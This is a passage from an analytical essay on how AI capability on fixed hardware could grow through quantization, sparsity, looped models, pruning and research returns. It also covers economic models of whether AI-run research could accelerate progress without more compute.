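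Reasoning can reduce how much useful work a machine does when it has a long queue. Qwen3.5 27B writes about four times as many tokens with reasoning on, so in the time it takes to attempt 100 tasks with reasoning, it could attempt about 400 without. If we treat the index loosely as a success rate, it would complete 42 tasks with reasoning and 148 without. The faster setting is better if the tasks are interchangeable and failures do little harm. If there are only 100 tasks and all night to do them, reasoning is better because it completes 5 more.

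For someone with time to spare, the ability to reason at length is a real improvement in the model. The machine could always have run overnight, but older models mostly couldn't turn the extra hours into better answers. Reinforcement learning changed that, so the same hardware can now do more, though longer reasoning uses more electricity and takes more time.

But this kind of gain can't compound for long. Epoch AI found that the output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. If that continued and nothing else changed, an answer that takes one minute today would take 25 minutes in two years and a full day in about four and a half. To keep the waiting time constant, active parameters would have to fall fivefold a year, and the model would need another source of quality to make up for its smaller size.

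An owner gains more when a new model reaches the old quality with fewer tokens or reads less memory per token. *The LLM Time Machine*, on the hobbyist site jhammant, compares Qwen2.5 72B with Qwen3.6 27B on the same 128 GB laptop. The newer model scores far higher and runs at an estimated 22 tokens per second, against about 8 for the older one. If reasoning made its answers four times as long, each would still take about 1.5 times as long as the older model's. With reasoning off, answers of the same length as the older model's would take little more than a third of the time, and GPQA Diamond scores would fall by only a point or so.

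In this way, models can already do with shorter answers some of what first required long reasoning. Artificial Analysis found in April 2026 that open models with reasoning off matched the scores frontier reasoning models had reached less than a year earlier. Developers had done the extra computation during training, so owners no longer had to repeat it for every answer.

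## How much further parameters can be compressed

The owner of a fixed machine also gains when developers achieve the same quality with less memory or less computation per token. They can store each weight in fewer bits, use fewer weights for each token, run the same weights several times, delete weights, or change the architecture and the training procedure. Few of these methods save both memory and computation. Using fewer bits is the simplest, but the number of bits per weight can be halved at most twice more.

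### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. The 4-bit format in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) allows 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Weights vary in size much more than these values do, so the format divides them into blocks of 16 and stores an 8-bit scaling factor with each block, which raises storage to about 4.5 bits per weight. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up generation for a single user, but it speeds up the arithmetic itself only on chips that can multiply low-precision numbers directly.

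A developer can round a finished model's weights, which takes little compute but often seriously damages the model below 4 bits per weight, or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) tested the second method, called quantization-aware training, on eight models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. At 3 and 4 bits, about 10 billion tokens of this training restored nearly all of the original accuracy. At 2 bits and below, accuracy stopped improving after about 30 billion tokens and remained below the original.

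Fewer bits per parameter also leave room for more parameters, so it is fairer to compare models of equal file size. Liu and colleagues found that, at equal file size, 3-bit, 2-bit and ternary models performed about equally well and usually better than 4-bit ones, while 1-bit models did clearly worse. (A ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.) A 2-bit model has 50% more parameters than a 3-bit model of the same file size, so a tie means the extra parameters only just make up for the coarser rounding.

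*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) instead favours 4 bits per parameter when the total number of bits is fixed. It used a different retraining method and tested three Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. If the best number of bits depends on the method, the gain from going below 4 bits is probably modest.

A formula from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, shows why the returns might shrink. They trained more than 465 small models at different precisions and found that rounding weights to P bits during training acts like a reduction in the number of parameters:

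N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

N is the real number of parameters and γ is a fitted constant. A machine that can hold M bits of weights has room for M/P parameters at P bits each, so N_eff = M(1 − e^(−P/γ))/P. As P falls toward zero, N_eff rises only to M/γ. If γ were 2.5 (an illustrative value), going from 4 bits to 2 would double the number of parameters but raise the effective number by only 38%. Going from 4 bits to 1 would raise it by 65%. The experiments covered weights of 3 to 12 bits, so the figures for 2 bits and 1 bit are extrapolations.

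The most optimistic evidence comes from models trained with ternary weights from the start. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model, with 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, performs on par with leading full-precision open models of similar size. Its weights should take about 0.4 GB, versus 4 GB at 16 bits. But the developers ran the performance comparison themselves, and the model is small. Ternary models may also need longer training. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites work on models of up to 3.9 billion parameters in which ternary models gained more from extra data than from extra parameters.

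| Bits per weight | Parameters that fit in 32 GB | Halvings left before 1 bit | Quality after suitable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16B | 4 | Baseline |
| 8 | 32B | 3 | Close to the baseline |
| 4 | 64B | 2 | Close to the baseline |
| 2 | 128B | 1 | Lower |
| 1.58 | 162B | 0.7 | Lower in most tests; on par in one 2B model |
| 1 | 256B | 0 | Much lower |

These sizes exclude the scaling factors and the memory for the conversation. Developers have already halved the bits per parameter twice, from 16 to 4. Halving them twice more, from 4 to 1, would provide only seven months of progress at the Densing Law's rate, even if the rounding did not reduce quality.

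### Whether long training makes rounding worse

Small models for home machines are usually heavily overtrained, and people usually run them at 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues found that these two practices conflict. They rounded finished models and fitted the resulting increase in loss to

δ = C(D^a/N^b)e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponents a and b are similar, so the damage from rounding depends mainly on tokens per parameter. Past some point, more training increases the loss from rounding by more than it reduces the original loss, so the rounded model gets worse.

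*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints (copies saved during training) of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. According to its fitted formula, doubling the training data makes the increase in loss from rounding 44% larger, while going from 4 bits to 2 makes it 45 times as large. Rounding a 7B model to 4 bits would raise its loss by 0.2 after 4.5 trillion training tokens and by 0.4 after 13 trillion. At 3 bits, the increase would reach 0.2 after only 300 billion tokens.

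Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by this formula its 4-bit version should be badly damaged. The predicted loss increase of 0.4 is more than the whole reducible part of Chinchilla's loss, which is about 0.25. Such severe damage is hard to reconcile with the wide use of 4-bit models. However, the checkpoints were trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so applying the formula to Llama 3 extrapolates about 70-fold.

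Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that more training data is the cause. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, rounding error stayed nearly flat for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In earlier studies, the learning rate fell as training went on, which made its effect easy to mistake for that of more data.

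They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different numbers of tokens, up to 100 billion. Rounding error at the end of training was about the same regardless of length. This weakens the claim that long training itself does the damage, but finished models still have the higher error, because reducing the learning rate at the end also lowers their loss. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model lowered the error, so developers can undo some of the damage if they plan for rounding.

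Simulating the rounding during training is a more direct solution. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (Dremov, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports 757 such experiments, mostly on models with fewer than a billion parameters. The 4-bit and 6-bit models came close to full-precision performance. Heavily trained models needed simulated rounding for a larger share of their training. By the paper's formula, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens should use simulated rounding for about 44% of them to run at 4 bits. Liu and colleagues had recommended about 10% after experiments with a much smaller model.

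Dremov and colleagues also found that for a fixed amount of memory, the best number of bits per parameter falls as training compute grows. Kumar and colleagues predict that the best training precision rises with compute when the number of parameters is fixed. Both can be true because a developer with fixed memory can use fewer bits per parameter to fit more parameters, which a long training run can use well. The fixed-memory result is the relevant one for someone with a fixed machine, and it suggests that 2-bit models with more parameters could become worthwhile as training budgets grow.

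### Doing the training in 4 bits

Developers can also do training arithmetic at low precision, which saves compute but doesn't necessarily give users a smaller model. Kumar and colleagues estimated that 7 to 8 bits would be most efficient and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

NVIDIA has since trained a 12B model on 10 trillion tokens with most of the matrix arithmetic in 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62% for a version trained in 8 bits, but was nearly 3 points behind that version on code. Linear layers multiply their inputs by large matrices of weights, and about 16% of the model's linear layers stayed at 16 bits. NVIDIA also evaluated the finished model at 16 bits, so these scores don't show how well it would perform when run at 4 bits.

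The 4-bit model's loss ended slightly more than 1.5% above the 8-bit model's. A gap this small can matter because most of a model's loss comes from text that no model can predict. Under the published Chinchilla constants, halving Chinchilla's training compute would raise its loss by about 1.5%. By that rough measure, the higher loss would cancel the doubling of arithmetic speed that NVIDIA lists for 4 bits over 8 on its GB200 chip. Switching to 16 bits near the end of training narrows the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) leaves open whether its findings on medium-sized models apply to larger production runs.

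### Using fewer weights for each token

A mixture-of-experts model uses more memory to reduce computation. Researchers measure the saving as efficiency leverage, the number of times as much compute a dense model would need to match the mixture. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that leverage rises as a power law as the share of active weights falls, and also grows with the compute budget. It predicts a leverage of more than 7 for a model with 3.1% of its weights active and a compute budget of 10²² operations.

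Sparser models also need more total parameters to get the full benefit. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), making a mixture-of-experts model sparser lowered the achievable loss at each of five compute budgets, but the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones. Tencent's *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, likewise finds that the best share of active parameters falls as the total grows.

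Released models have become much sparser. Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, uses 27% of its weights for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025, uses 10%. Inkling uses 4.2% and Kimi K2.5 uses 3.2%.

On a single graphics card, the remaining gain from sparsity is mostly speed. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B uses about 8% of its weights for each token. If leverage followed one power law, from 1 for a dense model to 7 for a model that uses 3.1% of its weights, going from 8% to 3.1% would raise it by a factor of about 1.7. But getting all of that as quality would require more total parameters, and the card's memory limits how many it can hold. With the total fixed, a sparser model could finish long reasoning faster but wouldn't necessarily give better answers.

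Ternary weights could offset the memory needed for extra experts, as *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) argued. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites one such model, DeepGrove's Maple, a reasoning model with 20 billion total parameters and 1 billion active. At 1.58 bits each, its weights would take up about 4 GB.

Dense models also contain neurons that contribute almost nothing to a given token, and software can skip them. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.4B model with 93.5% sparsity that ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version. The machine must still store all the weights. The method probably overlaps with mixtures of experts, since both save computation by skipping weights that contribute little to a given token.

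### Using the same weights several times

A looped model runs a block of layers several times for each token, which gives it the depth of a larger model without storing more weights. This saves memory but uses more computation, the reverse of a mixture of experts. Generation is also slower, because the processor usually has to read the block from memory again on each pass.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes through their weights, they match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Four passes through 1.4 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, so the smaller Ouro does about 40% more computation per token than the 4-billion-parameter model it matches, but uses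 about a third of the memory.

Looping improves a model's reasoning but not its storage of facts. In controlled experiments, Ouro's developers found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that, with the same training compute, looped models have a higher loss and recall fewer facts than ordinary models but match or outperform them on reasoning tests.

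The gain from more passes also levels off. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, propose this formula for a dense looped model:

N_eff = N + κ₁N_loop(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

R is the number of passes, N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated block, and κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted constants. Looping adds at most κ₁N_loop effective parameters, however many passes the model makes. When fitted to models with up to 8 passes, the formula predicted the loss at 16 passes with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula in which the gain grows without limit as a power of R. *Parcae* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from adding passes when a trained model is in use.

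Sparsity raises the limit, because a mixture of experts can send a token to different experts on each pass. Chen and colleagues trained a looped mixture with 1.3 billion total parameters that matched the reasoning scores of an ordinary mixture 2.2 times as large (2.9 billion), using the same training compute. But both models are much smaller than the ones that fill a graphics card's memory.

### Why denser models are harder to compress

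Compression removes unused capacity, and good training leaves less of it. A ternary weight can hold at most 1.58 bits, so a model that stores 2 bits of facts per parameter would lose some of those facts if its weights became ternary. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* gives a similar explanation for rounding error. Early in training, weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model tolerates small shifts. Late in training, the changes are often in the third or fourth decimal place or smaller, and rounding to a few bits erases them. Results from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce this conflict between training and compression.

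Pruning saves both memory and computation, but it has the same difficulty. If the deleted parts were less useful than average, the smaller model should have a higher capability density than its parent. Yet most of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined had a lower density than their parents. These included Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Minitron 4B, all made from Llama 3.1 8B.

The smallest Ministral 3 model was about 1.6 times as dense as its parent, but the parent's low density suggests that it had unused capacity. Developers may find it harder to repeat that gain with a denser parent.

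### Architecture and optimizers

Each attention layer in a standard Transformer relates a token to the text before it, and keeps a record of every earlier token to do so. Hybrid models replace many of these layers with ones that keep a fixed-size summary. NVIDIA's 12B model is a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2 layers.

The memory saved grows with the length of the text. If only a quarter of the layers kept a full record, the 15 GB that Epoch AI estimates for a 20,000-token answer would shrink to about 4 GB. On an RTX 5090, the 11 GB saved would hold about 22 billion 4-bit parameters on top of the 25 billion that already fit. For an 8,000-token conversation, the saving would make room for about 10 billion. NVIDIA didn't compare its hybrid with an ordinary Transformer given the same training, so its results don't show whether the summaries reduce quality. Hybrid models already have most of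 this gain.

Optimizers, the procedures that adjust weights during training, offer a smaller gain. The usual one, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each weight separately, while Muon works on each matrix of weights as a whole. One of Byrnes's readers credited Muon with doubling training efficiency. By the square-root rule, that would cut the parameters needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.4.

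It is uncertain whether the factor of 2 holds for the largest models. The small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to help just as much in larger training runs, but Muon was not among them, and the models had at most 29 million parameters.

### What gains remain

The table lists estimates of how much a 4-bit model on a single graphics card could still gain from each source. It excludes gains from better data and better teacher models, which don't depend on these methods.

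| Source | Reduction in memory for equal quality | Effect on computation per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going from 4 bits to 2 | 1–1.4x | Same arithmetic, less data to read | Extrapolated |
| Going from 8% active weights to 3% | None; may need more | Up to 1.7x less | Extrapolated |
| Looping | About 2x for reasoning, none for facts | 30–40% more than the larger model it matches | Measured, on small models |
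| Pruning and retraining | 1–1.6x | Falls with size | Extrapolated from one model family |
| Hybrid attention | Room for 1.2–1.9x as many parameters, depending on text length | Less on long texts | Guessed |
| A better optimizer | 1.4x | 1.4x less | Guessed |

Multiplying the highest memory savings from fewer bits, looping, pruning and the optimizer gives a reduction of about 6x for reasoning. A model could then reason as well as a 27B model in about 2 GB instead of 13.5 GB. That is a little over two and a half halvings, or nine months of progress at the Densing Law's rate. Hybrid attention could reduce memory by up to another 1.9x for long answers. For facts, where looping doesn't help, the combined reduction is about 3x.

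The combined gain is probably smaller than the product of the factors. Rounding and pruning both depend on unused capacity, so each leaves less for the other. A looped model passes each rounding error through the same weights several times, which may make it harder to quantize. If these methods overlapped as much as the four components that Gundlach and colleagues reverted together, the 6x would shrink to about 1.5x. Sparsity and looping are the exception, since Chen and colleagues found that each makes the other more effective.

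## Whether research can keep finding gains when compute is fixed

Known compression methods offer only a few more halvings, so steady progress on fixed hardware also needs new ideas. Researchers could keep looking for them even if the world's total computing power stopped growing. But people tend to find the easy ideas first, and researchers would have no extra computers to test the harder ones on. AI systems that do research might make up for this, because every gain in efficiency lets the same computers do more research.

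### A model of research with diminishing returns

Economists often describe technical progress with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = k·R^λ·A^−β

A is efficiency, meaning what a given amount of computation achieves, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant k sets the overall pace. λ is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β is how quickly new gains become harder to find as A rises. Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done to date doubles.

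Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a team of 100 researchers doubles efficiency in a year. Each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so the same team would need two years for the next one and four for the one after that. If the team doubled in size after each doubling, every doubling would take one year. In general, when research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times that rate.

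Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Effort then rises in proportion to A, because a more efficient model gets more research out of the same processors. Quality per active parameter matters directly here. If a new model does the same work with half the active parameters, the processors can do about twice as much of it, provided they have the memory. Replacing R with cA, where c is the fixed stock of compute, gives

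growth rate of A = k·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1, which makes the exponent positive. It is steady if the ratio is exactly 1 and slows down if the ratio is below 1. In the table, λ is assumed to be 1 and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| Who does the research | λ/β | Successive doubling times, in months | Gain in efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 6x |
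| A team that doubles each time | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 32x |
| AI on fixed computers | 0.8 | 12, 14, 17, 20 | 14x |
| AI on fixed computers | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 32x |
| AI on fixed computers | 1.25 | 12, 10, 9, 8 | About 180x |

In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so the return would have to fall as efficiency approached physical limits.

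Progress can also be fast for a while with a return below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI has just taken over all AI research. Developers could use the computers that trained the AI to run a very large number of copies of it, so the first doubling of efficiency might take only a month. With a return of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year.

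### Estimates of the return to research

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted each improvement into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimated return on this effort is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is probably below 1 but could be above it.

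For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for efficiency and a count of people publishing in the field. It combined these with broad prior assumptions about the parameters. All four central estimates are above 1, but none is significantly above 1. The table gives the central values that Forethought reports.

| Software | Estimated λ/β | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
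| Computer chess | 0.8 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Published authors |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Published authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Published authors |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Published authors |

For computer vision, the estimated return to research is between 0.8 and 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile). The return for the US economy is much lower, at about 0.25 to 0.32, so software research seems unusually productive. But a high return doesn't imply fast progress. Linear programming software has a return above 1, yet its speed has lately doubled only about every six years because few additional researchers joined the field.

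The main difficulty is measuring research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that in a young field, the number of people working on the leading systems may grow much faster than the number working on the subject in general. Counting only the first group makes the return to research effort look lower. Researchers may also omit an input, such as the growing compute used for experiments, and credit its contribution to people. Erdil and colleagues report that measured effort often explains progress no better than the assumption that effort has no effect. The chess estimate is also complicated by the compute used to test each proposed change.

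Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers that fixed computers can support depends on the compute needed to run a model, but the computer vision data measure the compute needed to train one, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples training requires. In a forum comment, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that doubling training efficiency raises the supply of AI labour by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.1. If so, the mismatch makes little difference, but he says he has no principled way to estimate the exponent.

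For language models, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate a return of 1.9 (range 1.1 to 3.2). A later Forethought estimate, based on computer vision, is 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6). A return of about 1 is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but a poor basis for predicting whether AI-run research would speed up or slow down.

It is more useful for estimating what would happen if people still did the research but the number of researchers stopped growing too. Suppose training efficiency has been improving threefold a year, which would bring a 27-fold gain over the next three years if it continued. With a fixed number of researchers and a return of 1, the gain would instead be 4.3-fold if λ is 1, or 7-fold if λ is 0.5. By the square-root rule, the number of parameters needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6, not 5.2. Companies could avoid this slowdown by hiring,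 but they couldn't keep hiring at recent rates for long. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and ten years of that growth would make it more than 4,000 times larger.

### Whether experiments set the limit

All these calculations treat research as only thinking. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and a freeze on compute would limit how many tests they could run.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that this limit brings the return below 1. They suppose that compute contributes two thirds of research effort and labour one third:

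R = (experiment compute)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3)

In their figures for an AI laboratory, compute grows about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and efficiency threefold. Research effort therefore grows about 3.2-fold, for a return of roughly 1. With compute fixed, only the labour part of that effort can rise as AI improves, which cuts the effective return to a third, or about 0.3. If λ is 1, successive doublings of efficiency would take 12, 20 and 32 months. Even their higher estimate of the return, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6.

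The formula assumes how easily labour can substitute for compute. Fixed compute hardly matters if careful thought can easily replace experiments, but extra thinking soon achieves nothing if every new idea needs its own large experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

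The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, AI-run research can accelerate whenever λ/β exceeds 1. If it is below 1, research can accelerate only if new ideas become easier to find as efficiency rises, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Their first estimate is 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, rather than compute in general, and that these experiments take more compute as the models grow. This estimate is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace experiments at all.

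The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They took that fraction from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%.

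For the second estimate, the assumption of a constant third also implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run has never changed. If those experiments have been the scarce input and nothing could replace them, research effort hasn't grown since 2014 either. But efficiency kept improving at a fairly steady rate, which is consistent with the Jones equation only if β is about zero. A freeze on compute would then leave the rate of progress unchanged, whereas people usually conclude from such a bottleneck that a freeze would slow progress. More probably, either the fraction has changed or experiments haven't yet been the only limit.

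Gains that appear only in large training runs, such as those Gundlach and colleagues found, are a separate reason to expect a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until someone builds more computers. But they also suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were expecting larger runs. With compute fixed, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the current size, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

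Forethought accepts that fixed compute would slow research but thinks there are ways around the limit. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need, so researchers can do more of them on the same machines. For example, Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 so cheaply that a laboratory can now test an idea on a model of that quality several hundred times for the original price, although some of that saving came from cheaper hardware. Better algorithms could also shorten the months that developers now spend training each new generation.

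Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps less if experiments have to match the scale of the best current model. A more efficient algorithm improves the test and the final model equally, so the test still takes the same fraction of the company's computers. Whitfill and Wu therefore include a separate factor for how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. This factor doesn't change their conclusion if it stays fixed, but AI researchers might keep getting better at these predictions.

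The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what research can achieve on fixed hardware. Participants compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on the same eight graphics processors. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. If that rate held throughout, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's time. But the participants could borrow ideas from laboratories with far more computers, and some of their gains may not carry over to large models.

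Most of the work in the speedrun went into ideas that failed, so choosing ideas better could save a lot of compute. But better choices alone can't keep producing steady growth. If one idea in ten works, even perfect judgement would produce at most ten times as many successes from the same compute.

The limit on experiments should be less severe for the owner of a single graphics card than for a company at the frontier. Developers can test a change to a 9-billion-parameter model at full size with far less compute than a frontier model requires, so they don't have to guess whether the result will hold at a larger scale.

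### How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI companies report that their models already do a lot of research work, though most of the numbers come from the companies themselves. In the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimate that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

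The last of these matters most to the dispute over experiments, because better decisions waste fewer experiments. Lines of code are a weak measure of progress because AI can write more code than a task needs. People also misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, who also estimated their own gains, reported 1.4x to 2x.

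OpenAI's figures mostly show how much AI its researchers use, and they don't show how much more those researchers discover. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise after late July came from access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently thinks this use is worth paying for, but if spending grows this fast and efficiency keeps improving at its old rate, the measured return to research will fall.

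Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help AI would need to give before progress could accelerate without more people or computers. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

They measure capability with the ECI. They set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. They estimate from the relation between ECI scores and training compute that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. Each further point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

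They estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The true figure is probably lower, since labour is only part of research effort. If labour's share were one third, as Ho and Whitfill assume, a fourfold gain would raise total effort by only about 3% per point.

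The threshold could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages of development improves tenfold a year. Using that rate would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that Anthropic's figure implies. But the estimate of 6.5 points compares models of different ages, so it probably attributes some gains from algorithms to compute. Correcting that would raise the threshold. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the effect of AI on research has been growing, so a gain below the threshold today could exceed it later.

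Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, models what would happen as AI takes over more research tasks. In his model, lasting acceleration has two requirements, and exceeding one can't make up for missing the other. AI must learn to do new tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work will hold back progress. The compute AI needs for each task must also fall fast enough, or a fixed stock of computers will be spread over more tasks without doing more work in total.

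*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) expresses both requirements as returns that must exceed 1. It estimates the return for new tasks at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of its own research work, but it publishes only aggregate results, so Tadepalli had to infer the pace of automation. The calculation uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling of this horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

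The return for reducing the computation needed to run models is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli says this figure isn't the probability of an acceleration. The computation needed to run models was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast it falls would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

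This result is compatible with the finding that feedback is currently too weak, because it concerns a later stage when AI does most of the research. But the model leaves out compute for experiments and training. If experiments matter as much as Ho and Whitfill think, a return of 1.07 is far too low for acceleration.

AI's contributions also suggest that it is better at some kinds of research than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. In METR's trial, six AI models tried to improve on a highly optimised speedrun record, with budgets of up to $10,000. METR estimates that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain, so they would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

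Such uneven ability could produce short bursts of progress. Suppose training consists of two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to almost nothing, training would still need at least half as much compute as before. Some kinds of improvement, such as making fuller use of a processor, also have a fixed limit.

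## What forecasts for 2027 to 2029 should assume

Forecasters often apply one rate of "algorithmic progress" to three quantities that change at different speeds. The first is frontier effective compute, which grows with both the size of the largest training runs and training efficiency. The second is the capability of the best model that runs on a given device, which depends mainly on how fast the number of parameters needed for a fixed capability falls. The third is progress if compute stopped growing, which would depend on how much efficiency researchers could find without more computers.

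| Annual factor, 2027–2029 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in frontier effective compute | 5x | 24x | 580x |
| Reduction in active parameters for a fixed capability | 1.7x | 2.4x | 5x |
| Gain in training efficiency if compute growth stops | 1.3x | 1.7x | 3x |

These nine factors are editorial judgements, not published estimates.

### Frontier effective compute

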